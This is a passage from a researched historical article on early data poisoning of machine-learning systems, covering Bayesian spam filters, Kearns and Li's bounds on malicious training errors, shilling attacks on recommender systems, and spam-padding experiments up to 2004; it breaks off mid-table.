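# Early data poisoning attacks on machine learning, from spam filters to image classifiers

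## What data poisoning is and how a spam filter learns

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. The system derives its own rule from these examples, called training data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. The examples usually carry labels, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, or photographs marked with the names of the things in them. Anyone who can add to or alter the training data has some influence over the rule, and an attacker can use that influence to make the system fail in a way that suits him. The early history of the idea runs from theoretical work in the 1980s through a dispute over spam filters to image classifiers and language models. Two questions about this history are whether spam filters were the first target that anyone recognised, and whether data poisoning could have caused Google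 Photos to label two Black people "gorillas" in June 2015. Answering either requires distinguishing what people speculated, what they showed in experiments and what they observed in working systems.

Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, in which the attacker crafts an input that the finished system gets wrong, without interfering with its training. A single spam message can do both. Suppose an advertisement for cheap watches also contains a paragraph of ordinary office words, such as "invoice" and "agenda". The message evades the filter if those words make it look enough like business mail to be delivered. If the recipient then marks it as spam and the filter adds it to its training data, the same message poisons the filter. "Invoice" and "agenda" now count slightly more as signs of spam, so the filter is slightly more likely to block a real invoice.

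### From counted words to a verdict

Programmers who wanted to stop spam usually began by writing rules. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes six months of this work by Paul Graham, a programmer known for his books on the Lisp language. A rule that looked for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives, which are legitimate messages that the filter classifies as spam. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch. Stricter rules misclassified more legitimate mail, and Graham estimated that for most users losing a legitimate message is about ten times worse than receiving a spam.

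So Graham built a filter that counted words, starting from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others that he had already sorted. It broke every message into tokens (roughly, words, including those in the headers and the HTML code), counted how often each token occurred in each group, and turned the two counts into a probability that a message containing the token is spam. "Sex" came out at 0.97, while "Lisp", which was common in his own mail and absent from his spam, was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. For each new message, the filter picked the fifteen tokens whose probabilities were furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combined them using Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability in light of evidence, which is why such filters are called "Bayesian". It classified the message as spam if the result was above 0.9. Graham claimed that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams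 in 1,000 and had no false positives (legitimate messages marked as spam), though he had tested it only on his own mail. A few months later, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reported five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, a rate that he did not trust because the sample was so small.

Graham's combining rule shows how evasion works. The filter multiplies the tokens' probabilities together to get A, multiplies together one minus each probability to get B, and gives the message a score of A / (A + B). Two tokens at 0.99 give a score of 0.9999. If the spammer adds two tokens at 0.01, A equals B, so the score falls to 0.5 and the filter delivers the message. It is hard for a spammer to know which words have a probability of 0.01 for a given recipient. Graham printed one spam that contained such words by luck: "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "Morris", the name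 of a friend of his.

Graham told Haskins in an interview that he had not invented the method but had found a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), four years before Graham's work, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained a filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. They required 99.9% certainty before classifying a message as junk, again because losing good mail is worse than reading junk. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of the messages it classified as junk really were junk. Adding some hand-picked phrases and about twenty other features, such as the type of the sender's domain, raised these figures to 98.3% and 100%. At the same conference, Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented another Bayesian filter, which caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham attributed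 the gap between their results and his mostly to their ignoring message headers, and partly to their small training set.

Graham's essay greatly influenced which spam filters people installed, whereas the 1998 papers had little effect. Luka (2003) reposted the essay to a mailing list in February 2003 and remarked on the many programs it had already inspired. Hayes (2003), in *Spam, Spam, Spam, Lovely Spam*, found several variants under active study at a conference at MIT that January. The Mozilla project added a basic junk classifier to its mail program, and some developers of the Python programming language started SpamBayes, the filter central to much of the later research. One of them, Peters (2002), had warned the Python developers' mailing list on 22 August 2002 that Graham had "pulled his formulas out of thin air" and that one part of the scoring was dubious.

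SpamBayes ended up with formulas from Gary Robinson, who set them out for programmers in 2003. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, the work of a group at Berkeley that attacked SpamBayes experimentally in 2008, write the raw score of a word w as:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham (legitimate) messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain the word w. Dividing the numerator and denominator by N_H·N_S shows that the score is the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains it. Because the score depends only on these shares, a user who receives nine spam messages for every legitimate one does not end up with a filter biased toward calling everything spam. Robinson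 intended this in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*.

Rare words need a correction. A word that has occurred once, in a spam, has a raw score of 1, and one message is no basis for certainty. Robinson therefore pulls each score toward a prior guess x, with a strength s:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))]·x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))]·P(w)

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word. Robinson suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. A word that appears in no training messages then scores exactly 0.5, and this initial guess matters less with each additional message that contains the word.

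Take some invented counts. A filter has learned from 2,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, and "invoice" occurs in 20 of the spam and 90 of the ham:

P(invoice) = (1,000 × 20) / (1,000 × 20 + 2,000 × 90) = 20,000 / 200,000 = 0.10

Smoothing barely changes the score, to 0.104, because it is based on 110 messages. "Invoice" is good evidence of ham. Then a spammer sends 100 messages padded with the word, and the user trains the filter on all of them as spam. The filter now has 2,100 spam messages, 120 of them with "invoice", and the raw score becomes 120,000 / 309,000, or 0.39. The word has lost most of its value as a sign of legitimate mail. The scores of rarer words shift much faster. A supplier's name that occurs in three ham messages and no spam has a smoothed score of 0.125 under the original counts, and ten spam messages containing it would raise that to about 0.61, though the spammer would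 have to guess the name.

SpamBayes scores a message by combining the scores of its most significant words, using a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate tests. It applies the method once to measure the evidence for ham and once to measure the evidence for spam, then combines the two results into a number between 0 (ham) and 1 (spam). Strong evidence on both sides gives a score near 0.5, and so does no evidence at all. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* explains that the project wanted this because Graham's rule gave almost every message a score near one end of the scale, so the messages it misclassified usually had extreme scores too. By default, according to Nelson and colleagues, SpamBayes classifies a message as ham if it scores up to 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" if it scores in between. (The project's FAQ, SpamBayes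 (2009), gives the lower cut-off as 0.2.) The message with two words at 0.99 and two at 0.01, which Graham's rule would have delivered, also scores 0.5 here, but SpamBayes labels it unsure and leaves it for the user to sort.

### How a sender's mail becomes training data

Spam changes, and so does a person's ordinary mail, so a filter needs fresh examples. The obvious policy is to train on every message. Graham wanted mail programs to have two delete buttons, an ordinary one and a "delete as spam" one, each of which would add the message to the matching pile of training mail. Hindle's *An Introduction to the Spambayes Project* describes a setup without buttons, in which a scheduled job trained SpamBayes at 2:21 every morning on the new mail in the user's folders, including messages the filter itself had put in the spam folder the day before. If the user moved a misfiled message, the next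 morning's run corrected the counts. Under either arrangement, a spammer adds to the training data just by sending mail.

Many users trained their filters only on errors. SpamBayes advised starting with 10 to 20 messages of each kind and then training only on mistakes and on messages marked unsure. By default, its plug-in for Microsoft Outlook retrained only on messages that the user marked as spam or recovered from the spam folder. The developers never fully settled whether this was better than training on all mail. Stone (2003), in *Training Question*, said it worked about as well, while Meyer (2006), in *more information please*, thought it was probably the best method but was not certain. Training on errors may give some protection against poisoning because it keeps spam that the filter recognises out of the training data, but padded spam is designed to go unrecognised. If padded spam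 reaches the inbox or the unsure folder and the user corrects the error, the correction adds the padding to the spam counts. A spammer who evades the filter can therefore get into the training data with no further effort. Nelson and colleagues similarly note that an attacker may be able to design mail that both does the damage and fools the current filter.

The remaining source of fresh examples is other people. Hayes described SpamNet, a commercial service with more than 300,000 members. Every message that a member marked as spam went to a central store, where software compiled the reports into criteria for filtering everyone's mail. SpamNet looked for messages resembling the reported ones rather than scoring words, but a word-counting filter can learn from pooled reports too. Pooling lets filters react faster to new spam. It also lets one message affect filtering for people who never received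 it, and lets a spammer who joins the service supply labels as well as messages.

Nelson and colleagues needed only a weak form of this access for their experiment. Under what they call the contamination assumption, the attacker can send mail that the victim will use for training. The attacker writes the body of the message but cannot freely choose the headers, and the victim always trains on it as spam. That label is correct, and the harm comes from the words the spammer chose to put in the message. SpamBayes's developers had long warned about wrong labels. Hindle told users that training on a spam as ham, or the reverse, would throw off the classifier, but he was thinking of careless users, and labelling mail carefully does not protect the filter against spam padded with chosen words.

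### Two meanings of "Bayesian poisoning"

From about 2003, people who wrote about spam used the term "Bayesian poisoning" for two different attacks that add innocent words to spam. In the first, the words are meant to get that particular message past the filter. Graham described this attack, without using the term, when he wrote in January 2003 that a filter that used every token would be easy to fool with "a big chunk of random text". This is evasion, and calling it poisoning is inaccurate because the filter doesn't change. In the second, the words are meant to spoil the filter's counts, so that legitimate mail starts to disappear and the user switches the filter off. This is poisoning, and the Berkeley group attempted it by filling spam with the contents of an English dictionary. The group calls attacks that leave training alone "exploratory" and attacks that influence it "causative".

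Retraining a filter on padded spam makes evasion harder but helps a poisoner. The filter gives the padding words higher spam scores, so it catches the next padded spam more easily. It also gives higher scores to legitimate messages that contain those words, which is the harm a poisoner wants. An experiment that sends padded spam to a filter that never retrains, and counts how much gets through, therefore tests only evasion. Measuring poisoning requires retraining the filter between rounds and checking whether it misclassifies more legitimate messages.

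## Corrupted training data before spam filters, 1985 to 2004

Well over a decade before spammers began padding their messages with innocent words, theorists were asking how much corrupted training data a learner can tolerate. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, had proposed a mathematical model of learning in 1984. In this model, the learner receives random examples and must, with high probability, find a rule that is approximately correct. Valiant at first assumed that every example was accurate. He dropped that assumption in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), although the paper was mainly about which rules built from "and" and "or" a computer can learn in a reasonable time.

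Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied errors in training examples in a 1988 conference paper, which they expanded for a journal in 1993. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* describes Valiant's assumption that each request for an example has a fixed probability of returning an error, which can be anything. The error may be chosen by an adversary who knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. The assumption covers more than wrong labels, because the adversary can also invent examples that would never occur naturally. Spam padded with office words fits this description even though its label is correct.

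### How much malicious error a learner can tolerate

Valiant suspected that learning under these conditions "is only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li proved it. Suppose the learner must misclassify less than a fraction ε of the positive examples and less than ε of the negative ones. Then the malicious share of the examples it receives, β, must satisfy

β < ε / (1 + ε)

The proof works by making two different rules produce identical data. Kearns and Li use four abstract points, which can be illustrated with four kinds of mail. Both possible rules label watch adverts as spam and letters from colleagues as ham. The first rule labels newsletters as spam and receipts as ham, and the second reverses those two labels.

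Suppose ε = 10% and the first rule is correct. Of every 1,000 genuine spam messages, 900 are adverts and 100 are newsletters. The adversary adds 100 receipts, so the spam pile contains 900 adverts, 100 newsletters and 100 receipts. If the second rule is correct instead, the genuine spam is 900 adverts and 100 receipts, and the adversary produces the same pile by adding 100 newsletters. The adversary makes the ham piles match in the same way, adding newsletters in the first case and receipts in the second. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases, so any rule it produces will misclassify at least 10% of the spam or 10% of the ham in one of them. More examples don't help, because they arrive in the same proportions.

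The adversary supplied 100 of the 1,100 messages in each pile, or 9.1%, which is 0.1/1.1. For ε = 1%, the disputed kinds of mail make up only 10 in every 1,000 genuine messages, so he needs 10 messages in 1,010, or 0.99%. In general, his fakes have to be as common as the genuine messages they imitate. If the fakes make up a share β of the pile, the genuine messages they imitate make up (1 − β)ε, and setting the two equal gives the limit, β = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary who controls more than this share can send genuine messages some of the time to bring his fakes down to the limit.

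The limit holds for every algorithm, however much data or computing power it has, provided that the possible rules include two that agree and disagree in the way the proof requires. The limit is also close to the best that can be proved. Kearns and Li show that a learner can succeed whenever β is below ε/4 if it finds a rule that disagrees with nearly as few of its examples as possible, though finding such a rule may take impractically long. A learner aiming for 1% error can therefore in principle tolerate just under 0.25% malicious examples, but cannot be sure of tolerating 1%. The proof assumes the worst mix of mail as well as the worst attack, so a filter might withstand much more if its user receives few messages on which the two rules disagree.

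Random errors are far less harmful. According to Kearns and Li, earlier work had shown that for some families of rules an efficient learner can tolerate random label flips at any rate below one half. Random flips are spread over all kinds of mail, so most newsletters keep their correct label and the learner can follow the majority. An adversary concentrates errors on the rare kinds, where a few are enough to hide which label is correct. Malicious errors do even more harm when the learner sees only positive examples. For rules of the form "A and B and not C", with n possible features, such a learner can succeed only if the malicious share of its examples is below ε/(n − 1). With 100 features and ε = 10%, that is about one example in a thousand.

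None of this shows that Kearns and Li were worried about attackers. The causes of error they mention are a teacher who is occasionally wrong, unreliable communication equipment and hardware faults. They wanted a result that made no assumptions about the errors, and imagining an adversary is a convenient way to get one. Theorists have continued to use this model. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) traces it to Valiant's early work, while *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* credits it to Kearns and Li, who themselves credited Valiant.

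Statisticians had already studied a version of this problem. In the contamination model that Peter Huber set out in 1964, most observations come from the distribution of interest, and a small share come from another distribution, which could be anything. One extreme value among a hundred can shift the average by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the good values as long as they are in the majority. Valiant's model has the same mixture of good and arbitrary data. But Huber was estimating quantities such as an average, and his contamination came from a fixed distribution, so no adversary chose each bad value in response to the estimator.

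### Fake customers in recommender systems

Research on recommender systems, which suggest books or films to customers, covers people with something to gain from corrupting the data. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts how much a person will like an item based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. Anyone can open an account and rate things, so a publisher can create fake customers who rate its books highly. Researchers call this "shilling", after shills, the accomplices who pretend to be satisfied customers.

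Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, trace the research back to Chrysanthos Dellarocas, who in 2000 described attacks on reputation systems such as eBay's and proposed a way to reduce their effect. In 2002, Michael O'Mahony, Neil Hurley and Guenole Silvestre published an attack on collaborative filtering. They measured its success by how many predictions for the chosen items reached the value the attacker wanted. Lam and Riedl also summarise later experiments in which the three researchers added fake users to a system and both raised and lowered its predictions for chosen items.

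Shyong Lam and John Riedl worked in the group at the University of Minnesota that runs MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They took 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 MovieLens users, on a scale of 1 to 5, and attacked two common algorithms. The "user-user" algorithm predicts the rating that user u would give to film i as

p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u,v)·[r(v,i) − r̄(v)] / Σ w(u,v)

Here r̄(u) is the user's average rating, and the sums run over the 20 people v who have rated the film and whose tastes are most like the user's. The weight w(u,v) measures how alike the tastes of u and v are, and r(v,i) − r̄(v) is how far v's rating of the film is above or below v's average. The "item-item" algorithm uses similar films instead of similar people, and predicts from the user's own ratings of those films.

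A hypothetical example shows how fake users affect the first algorithm. A user has an average rating of 3.5 and two equally similar neighbours, who each gave a film exactly their own average rating. The algorithm therefore predicts that he will give the film 3.5. Then two fake users who are just as similar to him join. Each has an average rating of 3.6 and gives the film a 5, which is 1.4 above that average. The four neighbours' ratings of the film are now a mean of 0.7 above their own averages, so the prediction rises to 4.2.

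An attacker's fake users have to look similar to real people. Lam and Riedl had theirs rate every film in the system, because the algorithms give little weight to people who have few ratings in common. Their simpler design, RandomBot, rated films at random around the overall average of 3.6. AverageBot rated each film around that film's own average, which MovieLens displayed publicly. Both gave 22 target films either the highest rating, to promote them, or the lowest, to demote them. Lam and Riedl tried 25, 50 and 100 fake users with each combination of design, aim and algorithm, for a total of 24 experiments.

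Against the user-user algorithm, 25 AverageBots raised the predictions for the target films by an average of 1.03 points, and 100 raised them by 1.30. The effect on recommendations was much larger. Before the attack, a user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 target films. The top 40 was used because the median MovieLens search ended after 40 films. One hundred AverageBots increased the number of target films by 1,918%, to about 11.5. The cruder RandomBots increased it by 1,649%, so the attacker hardly needed to know each film's average rating. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, likewise found that attacks could succeed with little knowledge of the system.

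The item-item algorithm was more resistant to attack. No promotion attack put an average of even one target film into a user's top 40, and the largest rise in predictions was 0.47 points. Lam and Riedl could not fully explain why 100 RandomBots meant to demote the target films caused the item-item algorithm to recommend them more than four times as often as before. Demotion with AverageBots worked on both algorithms, removing 75% of the target films' appearances in one and 71% in the other.

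One hundred fake users made up only 1.3% of the accounts, but they contributed about 340,000 ratings, a quarter of the total after the attack, because each rated all 3,404 films. With 25 fake users, the share was still nearly 8%. Lam and Riedl concede that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings. But an operator who watched only the system's overall accuracy might not notice the attack, because the average error never rose by more than 0.023 points.

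Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote under the user-user algorithm. Only people who have rated a film can influence its predicted rating, so for a film with seven real ratings, 25 fake users can take most of the 20 places in the neighbourhood. Lam and Riedl found that enlarging the neighbourhood to 500 places made the system slightly easier to attack. They recommended using the item-item algorithm and having trusted critics or volunteers rate new films. They also considered a competitor who wants to make all of a site's recommendations so bad that its customers leave. A spammer who hopes that users will switch off their filters has much the same aim.

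Lam and Riedl ran these attacks on copies of the data. They undertook the study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films on the live site. They looked hard for such ratings and found none.

### Amazon in 2002

Amazon's recommendations attracted manipulation, though most of it did not involve a learning system. *Customer Advice Troubles Amazon* (theodp, 2002), a post on the technology site Techdirt, relayed a New York Times report that a little-known author had used Amazon's "Our Customers' Advice" feature to recommend her own book over best-sellers. According to posts on an Amazon message board, the company then withdrew the feature. In October, Dash (2002), in *Amazon list shilling*, noticed that an employee of Viking, a company selling computer memory, had written more than a thousand shopping guides and nearly as many lists on the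 site. Viking's products turned up in almost any search for memory. Dash thought this was within Amazon's rules. In both cases, customers wrote the recommendations by hand for other customers to read, so there was no learned rule to corrupt.

An incident that December comes closer to poisoning. On Amazon's page for a spiritual guide by the television evangelist Pat Robertson, an automatic list of what "customers who shopped for this item" had also shopped for included a sex manual for men. Amazon removed the link. The software built these lists by tracking what visitors looked at and bought, according to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which reproduces a report by the news site CNET. Amazon's spokeswoman said its investigation had found that the result was not "that of hundreds of customers going to the same items". Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't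 leave anyone out* concluded that someone had tampered with the recommendations.

That conclusion is plausible, but it goes further than Amazon's statement. Amazon did not say publicly who was responsible or how they had done it. If the book had few visitors, a handful of people looking at both titles might have been enough to link them, whether or not they intended to. If the link was deliberate, it was poisoning, because a list compiled from counts of what people view together is learned from data, like Graham's table of words, and the pranksters would have changed it by supplying false data about shoppers.

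### Do planted links count?

Search engines had a similar problem. Google ranked pages partly by the links pointing to them, giving more weight to links from pages that were themselves well linked. To make money, site owners created networks of pages solely to link to one another and to the page they wanted to promote, which corrupted the data Google collected from the public.

Planted links, however, are better treated as similar to poisoning than as an early case of it. Google's engineers had written the basic formula for scoring links, and a planted link changed a page's score without changing the formula. Fake ratings also leave the user-user algorithm's formula unchanged, but a rating is an example of what the recommender tries to predict, and the system generalises from such examples to ratings it has not seen. A link is not an example of a correct ranking. If a search engine learned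 its ranking from the results people clicked on, false clicks would count as poisoning because they would be false training data.

### What the earlier work leaves of the priority claim

Valiant, Kearns and Li had a precise result about malicious training data, but nobody had applied it to a system. The recommender researchers had real ratings, a commercial motive for shilling and measurements of the damage, but they treated shilling as a problem of recommender systems rather than an instance of a general weakness in machine learning. Lam and Riedl cite 21 works, none on malicious errors in Valiant's sense, although they compare the contest between shills and operators to the one between spammers and filters.

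Research on recommender systems was not completely separate from machine learning. Kushmerick presented *Robustness Analyses of Instance-Based Collaborative Recommendation* at a machine-learning conference in 2002. Two years later, O'Mahony and colleagues analysed the accuracy of recommendations under "possibly intentional" noise, explicitly in machine-learning terms. The experiments of 2002 give recommender systems a strong claim to be the "first recognised target", if that means the first learning system that researchers deliberately attacked through its data.

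## Random words in spam and the dispute over Bayesian poisoning, 2002 to 2006

In 2002, the year O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre published their attack on recommender systems, programmers building spam filters began to ask how spammers would respond. That September, Tim Peters found a spam hidden among 20,000 supposedly legitimate messages he was using to test SpamBayes. He thought it had got through because it carried several headers that are rare in spam, such as one naming the sender's organisation. He wrote that no single trick could fool such a filter, and that 20 successes in 20,000 would hardly matter. Hoffman (2002) replied in *To think like a spammer* that he did not mean to belittle the results and was only trying to keep in mind a question from Graham's work about how well spammers could get past a filter if they knew exactly how it worked.

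In November the programmer Jeremy Bowers published an essay arguing that human malice would defeat Bayesian filters, and he wrote an editor for altering spam until a filter accepted it. Cadenhead quotes him as saying that the program was easy to write, but that replacing all the telltale words in a single "Nigerian" spam, the kind that promises a share of a fictitious fortune, took him "many hours". Bowers wanted to counter what he saw as hopeless optimism about the filters, but his result also gave the optimists some support, since few spammers would spend hours on one message.

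The optimists also had an economic argument. In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand?*, Tsai (2002), who wrote the SpamSieve filter, accepted that better filters would lead to spam that was harder to detect, but pointed out that spammers need people to respond to it. Peters said much the same in January 2003, in a newsgroup discussion started by Rubin (2003). He thought Bowers was probably right that spam could beat the filters by becoming statistically indistinguishable from ham. But he argued that spammers use capital letters and huge fonts because these raise the response rate, and that spam as bland as a letter from one's grandmother might not sell enough to pay for sending it.

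Graham replied in December 2002 that to outweigh the incriminating words in an advertisement, a spammer needs words that are unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as friends' names or work terms. These differ from person to person, and the spammer has no way of learning them. Bowers disagreed. A commenter called Jerf, who linked to Bowers's site as his own, wrote in January 2004 that there was "a strong core" of words that are ham for everybody, and that spammers would eventually exploit it.

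Both men were arguing about evasion. Even if Graham was right about private words, his argument did not show that filters were safe from poisoning. A poisoner can use words that appear in everyone's legitimate mail and does not need words that are strong evidence of ham for one particular person.

### Random text becomes common

Spammers were already adding irrelevant text to their messages. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free Bayesian filter POPFile, catalogued eleven of their tricks in a January 2003 talk, *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003). One message contained the words "suspensory obscure aristocratical meningorachidian" in white type on a white background. Another hid a news report about weapons inspections in Iraq inside a false HTML tag, where a badly written filter would read it but the recipient would not. A third put a passage on farm leases in the plain-text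 half of the message and a mortgage advertisement in the HTML half. Graham-Cumming thought spammers had noticed filters like his and had started to respond. He thought a small number of random words was unlikely to confuse a filter, and that if spammers reused the same words, those words would help identify their mail.

He also found long nonsense strings, which he saw as a problem for the training data. He noted that filters would need some way to keep their word counts "clean", and he planned to make POPFile discard nonsense words as they aged. He expected a single occurrence of a nonsense word to skew the calculation only slightly.

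Random text in a spam message did not prove that the sender was targeting a Bayesian filter. Some anti-spam services computed a short code from each message and compared it with the codes of known spam. Any change to the text changed the code, so spammers added random characters, called hashbusters, to make every copy different. Peters regarded random dictionary words as a newer version of the older random strings, and thought neither was much use against a Bayesian filter.

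Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that August that he had been seeing spam that seemed designed to beat Bayesian filters, but only for "a couple months". His filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Most words chosen at random from a dictionary had never occurred in his mail, so the filter treated them as neutral. Passages from books and news articles did no better, because they resembled neither spam nor the mail he received. Disguising incriminating words made them stronger evidence of spam. "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 in his filter, and "V1agra" had 0.9998. The spam that the filter missed was mostly a line or two of plain text with a link, and contained no padding. He warned that better padding was possible and that filters might eventually have to recognise and ignore it.

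Other people were having more trouble with their filters. In September, Garth (2003) asked the SpamBayes list whether spammers had begun attacking Bayesian filters "in earnest", because obvious spam had started getting through. He said he would probably discard one such message instead of training on it, since it contained so many good words. This was a sensible precaution against poisoning, though he did not use that term. In October, Boing Boing's *Spam ecosystem breeding hardier UCE* (2003) reported that no spammer had yet fooled every Bayesian filter, but that some tricks worked better than others.

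Two SpamBayes users discussed poisoning more directly that December. Chuck Lewis suggested that spammers were trying to "poison" the filter's statistics so that it would let more spam through. Kindred (2003), in *Is this a sign of future problems ?*, suggested that the random words might instead be a "denial-of-service" attack, meant to make the filter treat everything as spam, and asked whether that would work. The Berkeley group carried out this attack in 2008, but Kindred had no evidence that any spammer intended it.

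By January 2004, padding was common enough for the press to cover it. Slashdot's *Filter-foiling Gibberish Becoming A Spam Staple* (2004) summarised a Wired article in which anti-spam experts agreed that random words, though not new, were rapidly becoming a normal part of spam. Feher (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, pointed to a BBC report from the previous month about spam containing literary prose. In the same mailing-list discussion, vogt (2004) described the first messages he had received with two lines of advertising and twenty of random words. They passed his filter with a spam probability of 70%, and he expected that some training would enable the filter to catch them.

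Slashdot's readers disagreed about the purpose of the random words. One argued that their value lay in long-term damage, because a filter would give a rare word found in spam a high spam score and then misclassify the next legitimate message that contained it. Another had received a spam made up of phrases from charities' and political groups' literature, and reasoned that anyone who trained a filter on it would start losing those groups' mail. A third said that SpamBayes had been missing spam for a week or two, even after he marked it. Only the third reader described something he had seen his filter do, and his complaint was about missed spam rather than lost legitimate mail. None of them reported counting lost legitimate mail before and after training on padded spam.

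### Ten thousand messages to one inbox

Graham-Cumming presented measurements at the MIT Spam Conference that January. He first added random words to a short spam and sent the padded messages through POPFile. Only 0.04% were delivered. He called this a passive attack, because the spammer doesn't learn what happened to the messages.

His active attack added feedback through a web bug in each message, an image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. When the attacker's server received a request for the image, he knew that this copy had reached the inbox. Graham-Cumming then trained a second Bayesian filter, the attacker's own "evil" one, on the random words in the copies that got through. After 10,000 messages to one user, himself, this filter had identified a short list of words, any one of which was enough to get a spam through. Slashdot's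 *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), relaying the BBC's account, includes "Berkshire", "Marriott", "wireless", "touch" and "comment" among them.

The attack was evasion, because the attacker trained his own filter and used the victim's only to test messages. It fitted Graham's theory fairly well, since the words were peculiar to one man's mail. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. Finding a separate list of words for each of a million people would take ten billion test messages, and a user could stop the attack by turning off remote images. Slashdot readers also objected that a filter retrained on thousands of near-identical messages would soon recognise the part that never changed.

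There were easier ways to learn someone's private words, however. Montanaro (2004), writing in the same discussion as Peters, pointed out that spammers already collected addresses from web pages and public mailing lists, and could collect the words around each address at the same time. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied that he had tried this, and that about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address were "pure ham". Peters had seen a version of this in real spam, though very rarely. The spammer sent an advertisement as a reply to something the victim had posted and included the original text. Graham's claim that spammers could not learn a person's innocent words was therefore too strong for anyone who wrote in public.

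### The Dalhousie experiment

On 25 March 2004, Henry Stern and Michael Shepherd of Dalhousie University in Canada and Justin Mason of the security company Network Associates published a technical report, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*. They wanted to find out whether padding could make the filter itself worse. They distinguished this attack from the "Bayes poison" then common in spam, which was meant to get a single message accepted.

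They used Ling-Spam, a public research collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. They added random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words to every spam, 100 in the body and two in the subject line. A spammer could use this list without knowing anything about the recipient. The collection contained 982 of the listed words, which made up 43% of all its text. They divided the messages into ten parts and tested a Bayesian filter on each part after training it on the other nine. One version of the filter used all words, and the other discarded words that carried little information.

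If each spam message includes 100 random draws from a list of 1,000 words, any given word will appear in about 9.5% of the spam. If that word previously appeared in 1% of legitimate messages and in no spam, its spam probability would rise from 0 to about 0.65 under the formula that Stern and colleagues used, leaving out smoothing. Legitimate messages contain many of these words, and the filter combines all of their scores.

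Stern and colleagues reported that the attack lowered precision, the share of messages classified as spam that really were spam. It fell from 84.7% to 67.1% for the filter that used all words, and from 94.5% to 84.5% for the filter that discarded some. Both filters caught 99.6% of spam before the attack and 100% after it. Given the size of the collection, the precision figures imply that the first filter went from blocking about 87 legitimate messages to about 235, nearly a tenth of all legitimate messages, and the second from about 28 to about 88.

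This was a poisoning attack that made the filters less useful without letting more spam through. Stern and colleagues padded the spam in both the training and test sets. The filters had learned to recognise the padding, which helps to explain why they caught all of the spam. The legitimate test messages were unaltered, so the loss of legitimate mail could only have come from what the filters had learned in training.

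The conditions strongly favoured the attacker, since every spam in the training data was padded and the filter had no earlier, clean spam to learn from. Stern and colleagues did not consider the attack an immediate danger, and acknowledged that a real one would require the cooperation of all the most active spammers. They compared the spammers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, because a spammer who left out the padding would have a better chance of delivery than his competitors and would weaken the attack. A filter that had already learned from plenty of clean mail would also take a very long time to change, although a newly installed one would not have this protection.

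They proposed two defences against poisoning. The first was to ignore the most common words, which would leave little text to judge in some messages. They preferred the second, which drew on Graham's observation about private words. It would weight each word by its "trustworthiness", meaning how hard it would be for a stranger to guess that the user's mail contains it. The filter would pull the scores of easily guessed words toward a neutral 0.5 and leave the scores of friends' names and personal interests unchanged.

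### Was it the first?

The idea of poisoning a spam filter is older than the Dalhousie report, as Kindred's message shows, but measured results are harder to find. *Fooling and poisoning adaptive spam filters*, a technical report that Graham-Cumming wrote for the security company Sophos in November 2003, is the main candidate for an earlier measurement. Stern and colleagues cite it for the attack that sends one user thousands of messages with web bugs, which is evasion rather than poisoning. Graham-Cumming's 2006 review of the published research mentions only one earlier experiment on causing false positives, the Dalhousie one. He had good reason to include a measurement of his own if he had made one.

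The Dalhousie report is therefore probably the first published measurement of poisoning against a spam filter. Filter developers also came to know of its attack. *Bayes Evasion Theory*, part of a presentation about SpamAssassin, one of the most widely used filters, describes it as an attack "that does work". The presentation's heading calls the attack evasion, which suggests that people still used "evasion" and "poisoning" loosely.

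### Common words against SpamBayes

Later in 2004, at the first Conference on Email and Anti-Spam, Wittel and Wu of the University of California, Davis, presented *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, which tested whether padding could get a spam past two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They started with 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They then took a very short spam that both filters easily detected, an advertisement for a program to remove spyware, and added between 10 and 400 random words to it. For each number of words, they made 1,000 versions with words from a dictionary and 1,000 with words from a list of common English words, after removing some that were typical of spam from the list.

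CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", gave these results for each set of 1,000:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
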